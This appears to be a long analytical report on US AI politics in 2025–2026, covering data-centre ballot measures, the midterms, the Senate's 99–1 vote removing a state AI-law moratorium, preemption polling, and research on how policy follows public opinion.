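Democrats may since have gained an advantage on one part of the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that they led by 21 points on AI data centres among voters in battleground races. The poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group, and covered data centres rather than AI in general, so its result isn't directly comparable with NBC's survey, in which Republicans led on AI by one point.

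### What happened in the midterms

In the elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Voters in four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and voters in five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

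Opponents of data centres won all but one of the 41 votes. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments. Reason reports two exceptions, but Mills's figures account for all 41 measures.

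The communities that voted were not a random sample of the country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a developer wants to build a data centre or residents have organised against one. But national opinion was similar. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community, The Star reports. In October, about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed local ones, according to ABC News. In a Bowling Green State University poll in Ohio, 71% supported a temporary ban on construction, Trapnell notes.

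These votes are better evidence of sincere opposition than a poll is, because a town that turns away a data centre may lose tax revenue and jobs. But they don't show how the issue ranks against others, since someone can vote against a data centre and then choose a senator entirely on the cost of living.

The exit polls suggest that few voters chose a different candidate because of AI. According to CBS News, most opponents of local data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reports that the economy was voters' main concern.

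Candidates who opposed data centres had mixed results. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", as Trapnell recounts. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also took hard lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). However, Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing data centres because candidates from both parties had turned against them. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try a new message.

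Journalists disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits Democrats' victories to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), a post-election analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, is more cautious. It concludes that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The exit polls fit Hashim's conclusion better, because Democrats led on almost every issue and would probably have won without AI.

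### What campaign money can show

Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation had spent $72.3 million through super PACs by 6 November, Gage reports. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, mostly through Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million.

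Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered on election night, according to Hashim. Gage found that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the AI industry also lost. But in a landslide, many candidates lose for reasons unrelated to the groups attacking them, so these results are weak evidence of whether voters were responding to AI.

Primary elections are a better test, because the candidates belong to the same party. The most prominent was a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June, in which Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, who supported AI safety rules. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill and supported a pause on data centres, so voters were not choosing between strict and light regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)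 quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him. If so, the attacks may have helped him by making him better known. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that no candidates had clearly won or lost on AI alone. The spending shows that donors care a great deal about AI policy, but it isn't evidence that voters care as much.

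### Are electricity bills and jobs part of AI risk?

Much of the voters' anger had little to do with the warnings of 2023. The Star reports that Quinnipiac's respondents who opposed local data centres mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. Residents might object to a large factory for the same reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, similarly links the ballot results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a years-long campaign by Black environmental organisers.

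But dislike of AI itself probably added to the opposition. In a discussion reported by Mills, Cygnal founder Brent Buchanan said people in focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centres would increase surveillance. Few were persuaded when told that data centres also power satellite navigation and Netflix. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry that the world seemed to be changing faster and slipping out of their control. These are strategists' impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that lower electricity bills alone would not end the opposition.

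Fear of losing jobs is more clearly a concern about AI, because it is about what the technology does. It still differs from fear of catastrophe, because AI can replace office workers while working exactly as its developers intend. In the October ABC News poll, 65% of adults saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The most common fear on the list, at 73%, was that AI would hack secure computer systems. Developers can test for that ability before releasing a model, so at least one popular worry matches what governments promised to address in 2023.

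Different worries require different policies. Politicians could respond to anger over electricity by making data centres pay more for power, and to fear of unemployment by funding training, without requiring any safety tests. The votes against data centres are therefore weak evidence of demand for frontier AI regulation. They could still affect frontier AI, which depends on data centres. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

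The same problem applies to claims that AI influenced the election indirectly. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy. The argument is reasonable, but it is almost impossible to test with a list that makes voters choose between "AI" and "the cost of living". A voter who blames data centres for an expensive electricity bill could honestly choose either.

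### Could AI become a major issue quickly?

New issues usually matter little to voters at first, and some rise quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion. Polls already showed that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but he says they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. People who rank AI low today might react the same way once a danger becomes real, and Yank-Jacobs worries that this would take a crisis.

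The comparison with abortion is imperfect because by 2022 voters had known for decades which party supported abortion rights, so they knew whom to blame. In March 2026, most voters did not see either party as better on AI. An AI disaster might make them angry without giving them a reason to prefer one party, at least until the parties took clearer positions.

The figures from 2026 give this argument only partial support. Opposition to data centres grew quickly, and Reason describes them as practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. In the discussion that Mills covered, Mamo observed that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. But these shifts concerned something people could see being built near their homes. Over the same months, the share of Americans who named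 technology as the country's most important problem did not rise in Gallup's surveys.

Voters who don't put AI first may still want their representatives to act on it. In a Cygnal poll, only 1% of respondents said AI had driven their vote. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

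## What did the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 show?

Early on 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a block on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Such broad agreement between the parties is surprising because few voters rank AI among their main concerns. The block's leading supporter had expected to win only hours before the vote, which is some evidence against the explanation that senators knew the public wanted AI regulated and were afraid to vote the other way.

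### How the moratorium reached the Senate

The proposal, known as the moratorium, passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 May 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. It included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

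The House passed the whole bill by 215–214 on 22 May, after exempting state laws with criminal penalties from the moratorium, IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium, which took up about 450 words of a huge tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known the moratorium was there, PolitiFact notes.

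In the Senate, Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, explains that the procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, so a plain ban on state AI laws was unlikely to survive. Senate Republicans therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband grants in their text of 5 June. On 25 June they renamed it a "temporary pause", added $500 million for broadband and AI, and linked the condition more closely to the grants. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version, which let states keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the money.

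This created a new reason to oppose the moratorium. Campaigners warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the full $42 billion broadband programme, not just the new $500 million, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). A later compromise, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), suggests that this fear was reasonable. If a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit those funds to the new money. A senator from a rural state could therefore have opposed the moratorium to protect broadband funding, without having any view on AI.

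### The compromise and the vote

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort to keep the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its loudest Republican opponent. On Sunday 29 June the two agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children (States Newsroom, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's vote-a-rama*).

The exemptions covered general laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, 130 organisations pointed out in a letter that this condition could still defeat state laws protecting children. Cruz would not remove the condition, and Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday.

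By then the Senate was voting on one amendment after another in an all-night session. Cruz called up the compromise, told senators that it "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier, and withdrew it. He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. He then suggested adopting Blackburn's own amendment, which removed the whole section on AI, by voice vote. That would have left no record of how each senator voted.

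Blackburn, who had proposed the amendment with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a recorded vote instead. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote against the amendment. Cruz, who had defended the moratorium for weeks, voted to remove it.

### Why the margin was so wide

The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes a reporter, Diego Areas Munhoz, who counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium just after Blackburn backed out. Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47 votes. If all of them wanted to remove it, the count was:

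47 + 3 = 50 votes out of 100

An amendment fails on a tie, and three others failed 50–50 in the same session, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). The moratorium would have survived by this count, although one more Republican defection would have ended it. The count was only a reporter's estimate, and Cruz had an interest in claiming that his compromise was popular. Still, the count and Cruz's claim both suggest that the Senate was much more evenly divided on Monday than the 99–1 vote implies.

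Once the moratorium seemed lost, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, because doing so would have angered its opponents without saving it. Cruz joined the majority without changing his mind, and many other supporters probably did the same.

Near-unanimous votes can also have little effect. During the same session, Senator Joni Ernst reminded colleagues that the Senate had once voted 100–0 for a measure much like her proposal to end unemployment benefits for millionaires, but that earlier measure never became law.

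Trump's silence may have widened the margin further, since more Republicans would probably have voted to keep the moratorium if he had publicly demanded it. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reports that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium himself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, the conservative activist Mike Davis said he had texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral while Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks pressed him to support the moratorium.

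### What opponents of the moratorium wanted to protect

Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke about the moratorium just before the vote, so the debate does not explain why the other 98 senators voted as they did. Blackburn argued that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or on AI imitations of performers, while states had acted to protect children and entertainers. Her office's statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), added that states should not be blocked "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation". She was therefore objecting to the lack of a federal replacement, not to preemption itself, which means federal law or action overriding state law.

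Cantwell gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles as examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She also welcomed the chance to write a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. These goals are very different from testing whether frontier models can help make biological weapons.

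Many of the outside opponents were state officials defending their own powers. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Poynter (2025) reports that 260 state lawmakers from both parties objected too, warning that the moratorium would wipe out laws protecting patients, consumers and artists. State officials might well have resisted a ten-year federal block on their laws in any other field.

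Some conservatives were mainly hostile to large technology companies. On Steve Bannon's show, Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The vote therefore shows that the industry could lose in a Republican Senate.

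Cruz also named Governor Newsom among the politicians who "hated" the moratorium. Nine months earlier, Newsom had vetoed California's frontier AI safety bill. These positions are consistent, because a governor can want the power to regulate AI and still reject a particular safety law. Opposition to the moratorium therefore cannot be counted as support for AI safety laws.

The moratorium would have affected frontier safety laws too, since the House text covered nearly any state law regulating AI models. The Senate's vote to remove it left states free to require safety testing, though for many of the 99 senators this was probably a side effect.

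### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress sought to add it to the annual defence bill, but the bill became law without it.

Trump then acted without Congress. In November, the Institute for Family Studies reported that a leaked draft of an executive order would have told the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to "challenge state AI laws". On 11 December, Trump signed the final order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to fight state AI laws in court. The order also revived part of the Senate's plan by threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the order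 called for a federal law that would override them but leave state child-safety protections in place. That exception would have met one of the main objections from July.

Congress continued to disagree about how to replace state laws. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* described a "new urgency" in Washington to pass federal legislation, but also significant differences among the proposals. That June, the AI Policy Institute found that federal proposals still differed on whether states should keep their authority while national rules took shape.

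These later efforts are evidence that the 99–1 vote did not reflect lasting opposition to preemption. Republican leaders would have been less likely to return to the issue so soon if they had thought nearly every senator firmly opposed preemption. They may have expected a different bill, or a version with federal safeguards, to do better.

### What voters thought of preemption

Most of the available polls came from organisations with a position in the dispute. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety, had led 77 organisations in urging Congress to reject the moratorium before it published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Scholars at the Institute for Family Studies had criticised the moratorium before the institute released *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. On the other side, TechNet, a technology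 industry association, paid for the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

Two further polls accompanied the attempt to change the defence bill: the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) and *National AI Toplines* (2025) from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The AI Policy Institute asked about preemption again in June 2026.

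| Date | Sponsor | Who answered | Question or choice | For preemption or one national policy | For state authority | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–22 May 2025 | Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 25% | 59% | about 16% |
| 3–4 June 2025 | TechNet | 2,065 registered voters | One national policy, or 50 states mandating their own | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
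| 18 June 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Congress blocking state regulation for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | Voters | Blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | about 24% |
| 24–25 November 2025 | Demand Progress | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
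| 24–25 November 2025 | Demand Progress | 1,529 of the same voters | One national standard, or a federal minimum that states can add to | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Bar state rules, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them indefinitely | 16% | 70% | 14% |

In the two polls that asked directly about a ten-year block, most people who gave an opinion opposed it: 70% in the Common Sense Media poll (59/84) and 75% in the Institute for Family Studies poll (55/73). Republicans in the Common Sense Media poll also opposed it, by 50% to 31%, so the Republican senators who voted to remove it took the more common position among their own voters.

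Many respondents were probably hearing about the moratorium for the first time. More than a quarter of those in the June poll were unsure, and even a member of Congress had missed the provision. The June question also included no reason for the block and no mention of broadband money, although by then the Senate's version let states keep their laws if they gave up funding. The poll therefore measured reactions to a one-sentence description of the House version.

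In Common Sense Media's poll, which focused heavily on children, 70% thought Congress should not prohibit states from regulating AI because such a ban could roll back protections for children and teenagers. Like the senators' speeches, the result is better evidence of support for child-safety laws than of support for frontier safety rules.

### The 71% who preferred a national policy

TechNet's question did not mention the moratorium. Respondents chose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own", and the moratorium would not have created a national policy. In the same survey, 70% agreed that national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns. Many of the 71% could therefore also have opposed the moratorium, so TechNet's result does not necessarily contradict the others.

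TechNet also gave respondents no way to say they were unsure. On a similar question that had a "don't know" option, 22% chose it. Support for a national policy rose to 76% after respondents considered statements about China, small companies and the burden of conflicting laws.

In Demand Progress's poll, only 34% preferred a single national standard when the alternative was a federal minimum that states could exceed, less than half of TechNet's figure. The Demand Progress respondents had already answered questions about the parties' fight over the defence bill, and about a third of the original sample did not answer this one. But the alternatives offered probably matter most, because fifty separate sets of rules sound more chaotic than a national minimum with room for stricter state laws.

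Polls also differ on which level of government voters prefer to regulate AI. In Common Sense Media's poll, 53% trusted state and local leaders more than lawmakers in Washington to regulate AI, while 15% trusted Washington more. Annenberg's survey less than a year later found almost the reverse when it asked who should lead on regulation. People can distrust Congress and still think AI is a national problem, so neither result proves that they favor state regulation for its own sake.

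The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll helps to reconcile these results. It found that 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress passes its own law, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating it. The institute combines the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% may accept federal law eventually replacing state law, and adding them to the 16% gives 66% who might accept preemption in some form. The unpopular option is to block state laws before any federal law exists, which is what the House bill would have done.

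Opposition to preemption did not weaken after the Senate vote. In Institute for Family Studies polls, it was 55% in June 2025 and 57% that November, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The November question mentioned a military spending bill, which may have put off people who dislike unrelated provisions in defence legislation. Trump voters opposed preemption by 43% to 25%, according to Public Citizen. In June 2026, only 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

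### How much weight the vote deserves

The Senate vote is consistent with polls showing that blocking state AI laws without replacing them was unpopular in both parties. But the 99–1 margin greatly exaggerates public opposition. In the two polls that asked directly about the moratorium, 55% to 59% of voters opposed it. The Senate margin was wider because of tactics on the final night.

It is also unclear how much senators feared losing votes over it. In a Demand Progress poll, 46% of people said they would be less likely to vote for their member of Congress if that member supported a block on state AI laws, and 30% said more likely. Such answers usually overstate an issue's effect, because the question makes people think about it in isolation. Governors, attorneys general and activists were following the issue much more closely than most voters, and their pressure probably mattered more.

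The vote shows that Congress would not go as far in removing limits on AI as the White House's technology advisers wanted, even while the federal government was abandoning its own safety rules. A single vote cannot show whether public concern about AI had risen or fallen since 2023. The Senate had not voted on a similar moratorium that year, and the polls on preemption began only in May 2025.

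## Did political leaders' priorities move away from public opinion?

The Senate's 99–1 vote settled only one proposal in one budget bill. To judge whether political leaders moved away from public opinion, we need to compare policy with polls over several years. Political scientists use two tests for this, and a government can pass one and fail the other.

Agreement means that policy matches what most people want now. Responsiveness means that when opinion changes, policy moves in the same direction. Suppose support for mandatory safety tests rose from 60% to 70%, and a government with no testing policy introduced voluntary tests. Its policy would be responsive, but it still would not agree with the majority, who wanted mandatory tests. A government can also agree with the public without being responsive, if it never looks at polls but happens to want the same thing.

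### How often American policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro compared changes in American public opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Opinion seemed to affect policy more than policy affected opinion, though Page and Shapiro warned against concluding that American politics is responsive in general.

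Page later became more sceptical. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, accept that earlier studies found policy consistent with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, but argue that this could be a coincidence. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups, holding the other two constant in each case. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favoured it. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent citizens favoured a proposal and 45% when four in five did.

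The main difficulty is that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group influenced policy. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, the method estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero. Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed in the original data, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did.

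Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, objects to Gilens's decision, in earlier research, to look only at proposals that divided income groups. A reader who commented on Gelman's *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?* (2026), a blog post about Enns's article, illustrated the problem with four imaginary proposals and a government that gives rich and poor people equal weight.

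| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An analyst who looks only at B and C, where the groups disagree, will find that the chance of adoption is 50% whether 30% or 70% of poor people are in favour. Poor people will seem to have no influence, although they have as much as the rich.

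Enns finds no good evidence that policymakers ignore average citizens. Gelman doubts that this changes our understanding of politics much, since the truly rich may still have far more influence than anyone else. Enns agrees that the data cannot rule this out. The "affluent" people in Gilens and Page's study had household incomes of about $146,000, so they were not billionaires or politicians.

According to Bashir, the government adopted only 47% of the changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured, a figure that nobody in this debate disputes. It is therefore normal for a popular AI rule not to become law, and its failure alone does not show that leaders turned away from the public.

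### Why people may ask for more when government does less

When pollsters ask whether the government is doing enough about AI, the answer depends partly on what people think it already does. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough:

demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − actual level

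change in demand = change in preferred level − change in actual level

Suppose the public wants AI rules at 7 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and the government has them at 5. If the government cuts its rules to 3, the gap grows from 2 to 4, and more people will say it is not doing enough, even though nobody wants stricter rules than before.

Wlezien tested the idea on American opinion about spending on defence and five social programmes between 1973 and 1991. When Congress approved more money for something, fewer people wanted further increases. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) covers later research by Stuart Soroka and Wlezien, which found that news coverage gives people a good idea of which way policy is heading and that less informed people react too.

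This model is harder to apply to AI regulation than to spending. Wlezien expected the effect where policy is clearly defined and salient to the public, but AI policy has no annual budget figure that newspapers can report as up or down. The model also doesn't predict how worried people are, since they can be afraid of AI whatever the government does. It therefore applies to questions about "more" or "enough" regulation but not to Pew's question about excitement and concern.

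### Policy and opinion in three periods

| Period | Policy moves | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2024 | Biden's order (October 2023); Newsom's veto (September 2024) | Worry flat in Pew's surveys from August 2023; perceived harm down from 40% to 31% in Gallup's; support for more regulation up from 57% to 72% in YouGov's |
| 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order (January); AI Action Plan (July); order against state AI laws (December) | Worry and perceived harm flat; 69% say government is not doing enough in Quinnipiac's April survey |
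| 2026 | Voluntary testing order (June); bipartisan House bill (July); White House accord with AI companies (September) | Worry about the same; perceived harm up to 39%; "not doing enough" up to 74% |

Federal policy did fairly well on both tests in the first period. Worry rose 14 points in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and August 2023, the kind of large, lasting change that Page and Shapiro found policy most likely to follow. Biden signed his order less than three months later. By its first anniversary, agencies had completed more than a hundred of the actions it required, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The timing does not prove that Biden was responding to the public, since ChatGPT's release could have alarmed voters and officials separately. Newsom's veto failed the test of agreement, because Californians who supported the bill outnumbered opponents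 by more than two to one in the fairest poll.

The thermostat model does not fit this period well. The government was regulating more, yet the share of Americans who wanted more regulation seems to have grown. Either people's preferred level of regulation rose faster than policy did, or most of them had not noticed Biden's order. The two YouGov polls may also have used different wording.

In 2025 the White House's priorities on AI moved away from public opinion. In Gallup's survey that spring, 80% of adults put AI safety and data-security rules ahead of faster development. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan called for removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Opinion had not changed in a way that could explain this. The share of people who saw more harm than good in AI had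 fallen by 2024, but no comparable polls showed that support for rules had also fallen. The Republican platform had also promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI in July 2024, before any of the 2025 polls.

Unpopular policy reversals are not very unusual. Bashir notes that in Gilens and Page's data, the government made 23% of the changes that neither average nor affluent Americans favoured.

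Congress mostly did not act on AI in 2025, which is different from moving away from public opinion. The only law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May and which targets intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. In December, Congress passed provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and a House subcommittee approved more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of these measures addressed the catastrophic risks of frontier AI that had alarmed governments in 2023.

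Federal policy began to move back towards public opinion in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. He writes that Trump's officials had spent the preceding months dismissing national security concerns about AI. On 2 June, Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and to arrange early government access to the most capable ones. But developers could choose whether to take part, and the order expressly barred its use to create mandatory licences or approvals.

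Congress also became more active. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which addressed catastrophic risks among many other subjects. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It had not become law by early December.

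On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page voluntary pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies also promised to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

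These moves went in the same direction as public opinion, so federal policy in 2026 looks responsive. It still differed from the majority view, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted government review of AI models to be required rather than voluntary.

The thermostat model only partly fits 2026. It predicts that demand for regulation will grow after the government cuts rules, and the share of people saying the government was not doing enough did rise in Quinnipiac's surveys. But Quinnipiac first asked three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it may have missed the main reaction. The model also predicts that demand will fall once the government starts doing more. In Navigator Research's surveys, however, demand was higher in October 2026, after the June order and the accord, than in December 2025. People may not have heard of these measures, or may not have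 counted voluntary promises as regulation.

### What officials and experts believed

Policy is an indirect guide to what leaders want, since it also depends on courts, budgets and bargaining. Surveys of leaders would be better evidence, but there are very few. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI. That study, by Horowitz and Khan, covered 690 local officials, who approved of some uses of AI and disapproved of others, much as the public does. Both studies covered local officials, who had no say in the 2025 shift in federal policy.

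Researchers have surveyed AI experts more often, and experts are much more optimistic than the public. In a Pew comparison published in 2025, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. An official who mainly talks to people in the field would hear a far more hopeful view of AI than most voters hold.

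But people who are optimistic about AI can still support regulating it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters on 18 risks, from biased software to threats to human existence. Voters considered the risks more likely and more serious than experts did, but both groups favoured regulation. Expert advice could therefore have made officials less worried about AI, but it does not explain why they would abandon safety rules.

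Official statements show more clearly what the White House wanted. In its summary of the June 2026 order, the White House promised to lead the world in AI "without burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation" and to rapidly deploy "the best and safest tech". Safety was among the aims, but much more of the summary was about speed and American dominance.

The public had different priorities in an AP-NORC poll conducted on 24–28 September 2026. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability sample, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Fortune notes that only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Democrats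 and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation.

People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. The poll shows which goals they rated highest, but not how much innovation they would give up for human control. "Human control" could also mean anything from an off switch to a ban on autonomous weapons.

In the same poll, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 67% disapproved. Many people judge a president's handling of any issue by whether they like the president, so not all of this disapproval was about AI policy. It also didn't clearly help the Democrats, since 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The interviews ended the day before the accord, so none of these answers reflect it.

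### Leaders left a steady public

The simplest interpretation is that the government's priorities moved away from a stable public opinion. Americans' worry about AI hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, and most wanted more regulation throughout. The White House nevertheless removed the main federal rules and then tried to block state ones.

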